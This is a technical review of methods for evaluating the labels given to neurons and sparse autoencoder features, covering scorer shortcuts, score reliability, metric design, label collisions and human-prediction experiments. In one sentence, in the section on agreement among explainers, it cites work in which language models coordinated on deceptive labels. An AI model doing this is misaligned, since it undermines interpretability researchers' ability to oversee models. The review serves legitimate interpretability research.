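A high score is evidence for a label only if the scorer couldn't have got it without the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a rule that checks only the middle token beat the language models on Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the models. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so the study rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks on non-activating examples were in random places, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the models.

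Simulation has a similar problem. OpenAI's test files for GPT-2 list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts constant activity on those five texts and none on the rest has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activity. GPT-4's predictions from the labels averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the texts in this order, so it can't have used the order to make its predictions, but a correlation of 0.2 is clearly possible without knowing what a neuron responds to.

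A simple control gives the scorer another feature's label. On excerpts cut at random positions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was using the labels. The study also found no proof that the cues change which features score best, although it tested this with only one scorer and 49 features.

Choosing between two labels for the same feature is harder. Those 49 features had about two labels each on Neuronpedia. When the study split a set of test excerpts in half, the two halves led to different choices for 25% of the features with one set and 31% with another. Random choices would have differed about half the time.

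### The same feature, scored again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's score changes when researchers repeat the whole procedure with one part altered. It covers SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in most experiments. The researchers varied four things:

- the corpus, which was a general text collection called the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia or computer code
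- the sample of examples, with five random draws of ten excerpts from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance between features in their underlying scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. If the standard deviation is 0.10 between features and 0.05 between runs of the same feature, the ICC is 0.8. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.20 instead, the ICC is 0.2, and most of the difference between two features' scores is noise. The researchers call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and anything below 0.5 poor.

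| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Estimates can fall slightly below zero because the calculation subtracts the expected effect of noise.

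Rewording a label hardly changed its simulation or detection score, though this may be partly because the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases. Drawing new examples changed the scores so much that they were almost useless for comparing features. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical labels and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

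A low ICC is easy to miss in published averages. Across the five draws, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, because random errors in individual scores cancel out. If each of 239 features has an error with a standard deviation of 0.06, the error in their average is only about 0.004. But someone who wants to monitor or edit a particular feature needs that feature's score, which the average doesn't provide. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from different draws overlapped about as little as two random lists of ten out of 250, which share 0.4 features on average. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten Apertus features stayed the same for simulation and detection.

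Some of the low figures may not reflect scoring errors. A feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it responds to different things there. The disagreement between the Pile and C4 is harder to explain this way, since both contain general web text. The detection scores across draws were also close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 on Pythia, so even small errors could reorder the features.

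The simulation result is stranger because Pythia's average score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Each feature had its own random sample, so differences between samples should cancel out in the average, and something common to all the features must have changed from draw to draw. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing this shift would raise the ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still poor. The study's printed prompt also specifies one number per text, while simulation normally requires one per token. Fuzzing averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia in most runs, barely better than guessing, whereas Delphi's labels averaged 79% in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit. Fuzzing's low reliability may therefore come partly from the study's implementation.

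The researchers also compared three SAE designs. In their main table, design accounted for at most 15% of the variation in any score and usually for 3% or less, while the four pipeline choices accounted for the rest. If a new SAE seems easier to label than an old one, the difference may therefore be due to a different corpus or sample.

Averaging over several draws should help. If one draw has reliability $R$, the average of $m$ independent draws has reliability

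$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}$$

Raising Pythia's detection scores from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws.

These results concern reliability, as the researchers point out, and a reliable score can still be wrong. A test that uses only the money feature's strongest examples would give the label "British politics" a high score every time. Gemini Flash was the scorer in every run, so the table can't show whether a different scorer would agree.

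### Formulas that overlook a wrong label

Even when a scoring model makes no mistakes, its answers have to be combined into a score, and some formulas barely change the score when a label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the three pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three, and "dog" has perfect precision because both dogs activate the neuron. Only a measure that penalises both overly broad and overly narrow labels will give "pet" the highest score.

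The study imitates these two kinds of error by deleting and adding entries. The *missing labels test* randomly deletes about half of the correct entries, as if the label were too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases, both on real image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

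| Metric | Fell when correct entries were missing | Fell when wrong entries were added | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all data | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Overlap divided by union | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
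| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |

The percentages are averages over the real models. Of the 18 metrics tested, these five passed, two gave inconclusive results and eleven failed.

Balanced accuracy is the usual formula for detection and fuzzing, and rarity explains its failure. Suppose a neuron is active on a share $\pi$ of inputs and the label covers exactly those. Doubling the list leaves recall at 1 and gives a false-positive rate of $\pi/(1-\pi)$, so balanced accuracy falls by

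$$\frac{\pi}{2(1-\pi)}$$

For a neuron that is active on one input in 1,000, this is a drop of 0.0005, even though the neuron is inactive on half the inputs the label now covers. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 regardless of how rarely the neuron is active.

A detection test with equal numbers of activating and random excerpts would need a different sample as well as a switch to F1. A further experiment tested whether each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct concepts were known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88 when computed over all the data and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

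The tests are minimum requirements for a metric. They used concept lists that the researchers treated as correct, rather than having a language model apply a written label, so a metric that passes can still give bad results with a bad scorer. The study also classes spurious correlations as labels that are too broad, which overlooks the low recall of a label such as "British politics".

### One label for many features

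A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examines labels that experts wrote for 722 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" came from 18 places in the two models.

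The study measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and a label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

Some of the features labelled "plural nouns" differed from one another. The experts' notes describe some as active in algebra or scientific writing, and others as predicting "are" or "were". Others may represent the same concept at different layers, so the shared label would be reasonable. More than half of the repeated labels appeared at two or more layers. The collection isn't a random sample, since most of its most common labels concern gender or singular and plural.

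Detection scores can miss this problem because they test one feature at a time. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in one layer. Nearly all the excerpts that activate these features would mention coffee, and random excerpts hardly ever would, so "references to coffee" could score well for all five. They also prove that two features with the same label must get the same score in the extreme case where both are active on exactly the same test excerpts. For a concept as common as plural nouns, detection might reveal the problem, since a scorer would judge that most random excerpts match the label too.

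The proposed remedy, *discrimination scoring*, compares a feature with its neighbours, which are the $k$ features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour $g$ of feature $f$, the tester collects texts $t^+$ that activate $f$ but not $g$, and texts $t^-$ that activate $g$ but not $f$. The scorer sees only $f$'s label and estimates the probability $J(t)$ that $f$ is active on each text. The score is

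$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\!\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

Suppose the money feature has a neighbour that is active on vote counts in political reports. One text might be about a minister who sets aside £40m for buses, and the other about a bill that passes by 40 votes. The label "amounts of money" fits only the first text, but "British politics" and "numbers" fit both, so a scorer given either of those two labels can only guess and should be right half the time.

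Some details need work. The formula gives no credit for ties, so if the scorer answers only yes or no, "British politics" would score near 0 instead of 0.5. If a neighbour is active only on sums in pounds, every text that activates it also activates the money feature, so there are no texts $t^-$. The amount of computation seems a smaller obstacle. The suggested settings of eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each require 64 judgements per feature, and Delphi's detection test already uses 200 excerpts.

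The study also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, a correction that takes less compute. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too crude, because changing the label to "nouns in the plural" would restore the original score.

This study did not test either remedy with a scorer, and people wrote all the labels. Its author expects machine-written labels to collide more often. Exact repeats could be rarer, however, because explainers often write whole sentences, while the experts' labels averaged three words. Two long labels can still mean the same thing. The closest practical test is the protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which takes its hard negatives from similar features and uses Qwen and Mistral models as scorers.

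### What agreement among explainers can show

DECODE, the system by Kim and colleagues, measures agreement among three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It splits the labels into phrases, groups those with similar meanings, and calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{N - 1}\,w_k$$

Here $N = 3$ is the number of explainers, $n_k$ is the number that contributed to group $k$, and $w_k$ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Each label has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If all three explainers give the money feature the wrong label "British politics", the agreement is 1. If one of them writes the correct label "amounts of money" instead, the agreement falls to 1/3.

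Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence that a label is correct when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three explainers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of features, and they will seldom produce the same wrong label. But if the examples for one feature in five lead all three to the same wrong label, each is still right 80% of the time, and 20% of the labels they agree on are wrong. Explainers trained on similar text and shown similar examples are probably somewhere between these extremes.

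Kim and colleagues use fuzzing and detection scores as a second check, but these aren't fully independent of the explainers, because Llama produced them, including those for its own labels. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias but expect it to be small, because the scorer classifies excerpts and doesn't rate the labels. That should keep Llama from simply favouring its own labels, though it could still misread an excerpt the same way when labelling and when scoring. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Lermen and colleagues in which language models coordinated on deceptive labels.

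Three interpretability researchers used the system to sort all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each inspected a small share of the features by hand, and between 85 and 106 of those received a final category. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| No coherent pattern in the feature | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
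| Label misses a surface pattern | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Label misses the context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three attributed most failures to the SAE, so better explainers would fix only a minority of them. The totals for the smaller categories are much less certain. For missed surface patterns, Expert 1's total was 70 features, extrapolated from three sorted by hand, and Expert 2's was 1,187, extrapolated from six.

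To check the sorting, one researcher spent about eight hours relabelling 233 of the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Against these reference labels, the experts' decisions had an average F1 across the five categories of between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's had between 0.23 and 0.29. The system had selected many features for the experts because they were ambiguous, so the classifier probably does better on typical ones. The reference labels also depend largely on one person's judgement.

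The researchers then replaced the experts with fixed rules based on the automatic scores and the similarity between features. The rules identified only 10% of the features labelled in the reference as having no coherent pattern, and classified 58% of those features as well explained. The sessions with experts identified between 67% and 87% of them, even though the classifier made most of the decisions.

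## What people can predict from a feature's examples

In the DECODE sessions, the only standard for marking the experts' decisions was one researcher's judgement.

Another problem with asking people whether a label seems right is that they can feel they understand a feature when they don't. Anyone who reads the money feature's top examples, for instance, will probably approve "British politics". In controlled experiments, people instead predict something, such as which of two new images activates a unit. Experimenters can check the predictions against the network's recorded activity, so a mistaken feeling of understanding can show up as a low score.

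### Finding the word that doesn't belong

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the *intruder test* for topic models, which are an older way of finding themes in a collection of documents. A topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and people read the most probable words to work out what the topic is about. Researchers usually judged topic models by how well they predicted new documents and assumed that the topics made sense to people.

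In the test, a rater sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that raters can't identify it just by its rarity. Given "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the other five words have nothing in common, raters can only guess and will be right one time in six.

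Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles and had eight crowd workers take each test. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted new documents best, but the workers did worst at finding its intruders. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to get lower human scores. The same could be true of SAEs, whose training also rewards statistical fit.

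The test of the correlated model may have been harder, however. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of its intruders came from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot.

One topic from the *New York Times* included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. "Legislation" would be a natural label for the topic, but it wouldn't cover "taxis" either.

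### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a similar test on 767 units from nine image networks, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. Each worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Workers saw no label and didn't have to put the pattern into words.

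Workers were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. The nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. GoogLeNet was the oldest network, and none of the others was easier to interpret. The most recent designs were slightly harder to interpret. All nine are small by current standards, so the study doesn't settle whether much larger models would be easier to interpret.

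The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images, like the examples, were extreme. For two of the networks, the researchers kept the same examples but took the new images from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activity. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell nearly to chance when the examples were synthetic images. Seeing a unit's top examples had mainly taught people to recognise other top examples. The units people predicted well in the easy version also weren't necessarily the ones they predicted well in the harder versions.

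### Which part of the image matters

Photographs also contain misleading cues. As Zimmermann and colleagues point out, the top images for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show birds. A worker who thinks the unit responds to beaks or blue sky could still choose the right image.

An earlier experiment avoids this by showing two copies of the same image. If both copies show a bird, recognising birds doesn't help. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used this design. Each copy had a different square covered, and participants chose the copy that activated the unit more. One square was placed where covering the image reduced the activation most, and the other where covering it reduced the activation least. The study tested units in GoogLeNet with 323 crowd workers and two experts, the paper's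 first authors.

| Examples shown | Crowd workers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Workers who saw no examples, and so knew nothing about the unit, still scored 60%. They may have assumed that it responded to whatever was most prominent. A rule that chose the copy with the main object less hidden scored 63%, as did a rule that chose the copy whose covered patch had less contrast. Workers with examples beat guessing by 17 percentage points, but only about seven of those points came from the examples, so a comparison with guessing alone would have made the examples seem more than twice as useful as they were.

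The difference between 67% here and 80% in the later study is what one would expect if people often recognise the kind of image that activates a unit without knowing which part of the image matters. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different units and tasks.

### Neurons and dictionary directions

Those two experiments tested a network's own units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) compared neurons with directions from a learned dictionary. For each of 80 neurons from each of two image networks, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

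Participants again chose between two new images. Each saw either neurons or dictionary directions. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments successfully.

The first experiment had a flaw that also appeared in earlier studies. The strongly activating images and the contrasting ones often showed different kinds of object. A participant could, for example, reason that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys and choose the image without a monkey. The second and third experiments therefore used contrasting images from the same or related categories.

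| Network | Contrasting images | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Least activating | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. Participants made 37% fewer mistakes with dictionary directions than with neurons in the second experiment, and 19% fewer in the third, which is a moderate advantage. Some participants may still have relied on the kind of object. The researchers looked through the trials and judged that matching had only partly solved this problem.

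The choice of unit also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet50 and VGG16 scored about the same on neurons, but ResNet50 did better on dictionary directions. The 2023 finding that larger networks are no easier to interpret might not hold for dictionary features.

Colin and colleagues didn't test SAEs. They consider their own method more stable, and it can't produce directions with negative values, which don't occur in the layers they studied. They also fitted a separate small dictionary to each neuron's top images, whereas researchers normally train an SAE on a layer's activity across a whole dataset. The results support the general idea behind SAEs but don't show how well people understand SAE features.

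### Crowd ratings beyond the top images

Unlike these experiments, *Beyond Top Activations*, whose final version appeared in 2026, tested labels. It used crowd workers in place of the usual language-model scorer. Each worker sees a label and 15 images and selects the images that fit the label. A program then correlates the answers with the neuron's activity. Workers never see that activity, so finding a label convincing doesn't let them raise its score.

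Having three people rate every image in the dataset would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper, but if the label fits one image in 1,000, a sample of 180 will contain no fitting image 84% of the time, in which case the correlation can't be estimated.

The first version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, solves this with importance sampling. The researchers first use SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to estimate whether the label fits each image. They then pick image $i$ with a probability roughly proportional to

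$$|\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i|$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the neuron's activity and $\tilde c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate, both standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This favours images on which the neuron is very active and the label seems to fit. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image that is 50 times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample gets a fiftieth of the weight. The method needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

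The other problem is careless or mistaken answers. In a trial with five neurons and nine raters per image, about 13% of answers were wrong. If a label fits 100 of 100,000 images, a rater with that error rate would correctly select 87 of those 100 and wrongly select almost 13,000 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine several ratings with Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the label fits an image, $\eta$ the error rate, and $\alpha$ the number of raters out of $m$ who say that it fits. If the raters' errors are independent, the probability $P$ that the label really fits is given by

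$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2\alpha-m}$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.13$, three yes answers out of three give a probability of 0.94, but two out of three give only 0.26. A majority vote would treat both as a definite yes.

SigLIP can also provide a separate prior for each image. If that prior is 0.5, two yes answers out of three raise the probability to 0.87. If it is 0.001, even three yes answers raise the probability to only 0.23, so a very low prior can outweigh a unanimous answer. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that people may make the same mistake about an ambiguous image. Letting the error rate vary between images didn't improve the results.

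The final study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. Three people rated 180 images for each label, at a cost of about $2. The table gives the average correlation over both networks.

| Method | How it finds a label | Majority vote | Bayes, same prior for all images | Bayes, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the neuron's activity, using SigLIP's estimates | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.213 |
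| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts to the neuron using CLIP, an image-text model | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | Searches the dataset's category names | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | Has a language-model agent run experiments | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the top images | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.104 |

The two methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to their reliance on the top images and to their labels varying more in quality. Earlier crowd studies, including one that evaluated Describe-and-Dissect, had asked only whether a label matched the top images. To measure how much the wider sample of images changed the ranking, the same raters would need to score the same labels on the top images alone.

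Linear Explanations came first under all three ways of combining ratings, but its large lead in the last column deserves some caution because the method uses SigLIP to find labels and that column uses SigLIP to help judge them. Its score nearly doubled with the SigLIP prior, a larger gain than any other method's. Better labels might benefit more from reduced noise, but the explainer and the judge may also make the same mistakes. With the same prior for all images, its lead over CLIP-Dissect wasn't statistically significant in either network, though it still significantly beat both language-model methods.

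In the trial, SigLIP alone estimated the correlation about as well as 800 human ratings per label. The final study collected only 540, so dropping SigLIP from the judging would have made the scores less accurate. This comparison comes from the same five neurons, which the researchers had chosen for their clear concepts, such as "lizard". People may have more of an advantage on subtler labels, although the researchers warn that non-expert raters could favour simple labels.

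All the correlations were low. The test allowed only one concept per label, and one concept can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several things. Some methods can combine concepts in a label, and these combined labels generally scored higher in a separate automated test, reaching 0.38 for ResNet50.

### The intruder test on language-model features

Controlled tests of what people can predict about language-model features seem rare. In *SAEExplainer*, raters used a label to choose between two texts on similar subjects. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, left out the label and adapted the intruder test of Chang and colleagues.

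A rater sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each and tries to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the intruder activates other features. Marks show which tokens activate the feature in the four excerpts, and a program marks about the same number of tokens at random in the intruder. A rater who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

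Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the highest tenth of the feature's activity. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They also gave the test to Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose scores for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which were mostly higher.

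These results suggest that people can recognise a pattern in many SAE features without a label. However, both raters were specialists who had designed the test, and they saw only about 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for most features. If a rater's true accuracy on a feature is 64%, their score over 10 sets has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the scores for single features are imprecise. The random marks may also reveal the intruder. If the marked tokens are nouns in four excerpts and a comma and half a word in the fifth, a rater can find the intruder without knowing what the nouns have in common.

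In another version, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of its activity range. When four excerpts were among the strongest and the fifth activated the feature weakly, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. So for many features, the weak examples look different from the strong ones.

### When a rater uses a different cue

A forced-choice test records which answer a rater gave, but not why. Suppose a rater takes the intruder test on the money feature and wrongly believes the feature responds to British politics. The rater picks the excerpt that isn't about British politics, guessing if there are several. In the made-up table for this feature, 96% of its strongest examples are about British politics, compared with 22% of examples across all strengths and 2% of texts that don't activate it. The expected scores for this rater and for one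 who has the right idea are below.

| What the rater has in mind | Strongest examples | Examples of all strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts of money | 98% | 91% |
| British politics | 91% | 25% |

On the strongest examples, a rater with the wrong idea does almost as well as one with the right idea. Including examples from the whole range of activity exposes the mistake here, but only because most of the weaker examples are not political. It wouldn't expose the mistake of a rater who thought the "coff" feature found by Ronge and colleagues responded to coffee.

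The same problem affects comparisons between people and language models. Claude's scores could agree closely with human scores even if Claude and the human raters noticed different patterns, because a feature with narrow, repetitive examples is easy for both. The agreement shows that they found the same features easy. This is useful for replacing human raters with a model in this test, but it doesn't validate any particular label.

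Researchers could find out which cue people use by having them choose between texts like those in the protocol for the money feature, such as a grocery bill and a minister's speech that doesn't mention money.

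## How expectation and lack of expertise shape human labels

The raters in those experiments gave answers that a program could check against the network. People who label features for a catalogue or a paper usually have no such check. They read a list of examples and write down what they think the examples share, and nothing corrects them if they see the wrong pattern or one that isn't there.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

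*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron in BERT could seem to represent one simple concept when it represented something far more complex. Many neurons seemed to represent a clear concept in one dataset and a completely different one in another. The same happened with weighted combinations of neurons, so it could also affect SAE features, whose directions are such combinations.

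Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to common text collections, which contain only narrow subsets of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. A made-up example shows how the two could combine. Suppose a corpus has 50 topics with 200 sentences each, and sentences on the same topic have similar activations. Along some arbitrary direction, the topic averages have a standard deviation of 3, and the sentences within each topic have a standard deviation of 1. About nine of the ten sentences furthest along that direction will typically come from one topic. A reader will see a clear pattern even if the direction is random, and a corpus with other topics will produce a different pattern.

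The reader in this example describes the sentences correctly, so the label is spurious rather than invented. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis on several datasets, which would probably expose the mistake. If the money feature's examples came from American shopping sites as well as British newspapers, few readers would propose "British politics". But adding datasets helps less when a reader can find a pattern in any list.

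### Faces in noise

Psychologists have measured how readily people see what they expect to see. In *Seeing Jesus in toast*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2014) showed participants images of pure noise and led them to believe that half contained faces or letters. Participants reported seeing faces 34% of the time and letters 38%.

Some of these reports may have been guesses, since people who expect a face in half the images have a reason to say yes sometimes even when they see none. Whether a report was a guess or a sincere mistake matters less for labelling, because both are equally misleading once they are in a catalogue.

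Several groups have reused this design, and the basic effect seems reliable, although the rate probably depends on the images and instructions. The effect also varies between people. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, people with more vivid mental imagery were more prone to seeing faces in both still and moving noise. This link did not appear when the visual surroundings were nearly uniform.

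The better-known claim that people see more false patterns when they lack control has weaker support. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, false correlations in stock market information, and conspiracies. *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* reported seven experiments, with partly different measures, that found no such effect, and its Bayesian analyses favoured the absence of an effect. These results give little reason to worry about whether a labeller feels in control.

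Applying the noise experiments to feature labelling is an inference, because labellers read text, can usually take their time, and often see examples that have something real in common. But a catalogue with a blank space for every feature's description also leads labellers to expect that every feature can be described. There are also far more possible patterns to find in text than in a search for faces.

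### Testing a guess with more of the same

A person's first idea also affects which evidence they look for next. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked people to test number triples against a hidden rule, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. Jhaveri and colleagues tested language models on a version of this task with the same format and starting example.

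The rule is "increasing numbers". According to *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, 23 of Wason's 29 students got it wrong on their first attempt. Most had an idea such as "even numbers going up by two" and proposed only triples that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. These triples also fitted the true rule, so every answer the students received seemed to confirm their mistaken idea.

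This result has replicated well. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a first-attempt success rate of about 20% across several studies, almost the same as Wason's. It also notes that Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than the obvious guesses, which is the case where confirming tests fail.

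A feature's top examples can similarly suggest a label that is too narrow, such as "sums in pounds sterling" for the money feature. A labeller with a fixed list of examples is worse off than Wason's students, who could have tested 1, 2, 3. This parallel is also an inference, based on the structure of the two tasks and not on an experiment with labellers.

Telling people to look for counterexamples hasn't reliably helped. Branchini and colleagues cite work by Gorman and colleagues in which this instruction improved results in a card game but not in the original number task. A well-chosen contrast has worked better. In another version of the task, participants look for two complementary rules and see one example of each. With 2, 4, 6 as the first example, about 75% succeeded when the second was 6, 4, 2, compared with 34% for 9, 8, 1 and 20% for 4, 4, 4. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4,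 6 only in order, the one property that matters.

Branchini and colleagues also had participants list the properties of the triple 2-4-6, find the opposite of each property, and test triples with those opposites. This nearly doubled the success rate. If the same holds for features, hard negatives should help people write labels as well as test them.

### A single blinded rater

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no measure of interpretability they trusted more than human judgement. Their main human evaluation used one rater, Adam Jermyn, a member of the research team who had helped write the scoring rubric. He scored SAE features and neurons blind.

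The researchers divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from across the range to avoid relying on the strongest examples. Following the rubric, the rater formed an interpretation from all the intervals and from the tokens that the unit made more likely, then scored each interval on five items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
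| How well the most active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their strength clearly separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth item applies only when the third gets less than full marks. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis. Intervals with stronger activity fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker activity.

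This is good evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. Blinding makes favouritism an unlikely explanation, although an experienced rater might sometimes recognise whether a unit was a feature or a neuron. Jermyn was also clearly willing to say that he saw nothing. Claude's predictions from written explanations were better for the features too.

The study can't show how often his interpretations were correct. He judged each one against the examples that had suggested it, so a coherent but false interpretation, such as "coffee" for the "coff" feature, could score highly. The 412 scores aren't independent, because intervals from the same unit share an interpretation. With no second rater, the study also can't separate how clear the features are from how readily one person sees patterns.

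The human check on the random-weights model was even weaker, because Bricken and colleagues describe no blinding for it. Researchers who know that a network is random may give up sooner on interpreting its features. Bricken and colleagues did publish the features and invite readers to inspect them.

### What a rater needs to know

Some features are hard to judge without specialist knowledge. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to DNA sequences and also to the punctuation in "5'-TCT". A biologist would recognise 5' as the notation for one end of a DNA strand, but another reader might count the punctuation as an exception to the label "DNA". A second feature responds to the first byte of an encoded Hebrew letter and promotes the bytes that complete it. Labelling this feature requires some knowledge of how computers store Hebrew, but not the ability to read it.

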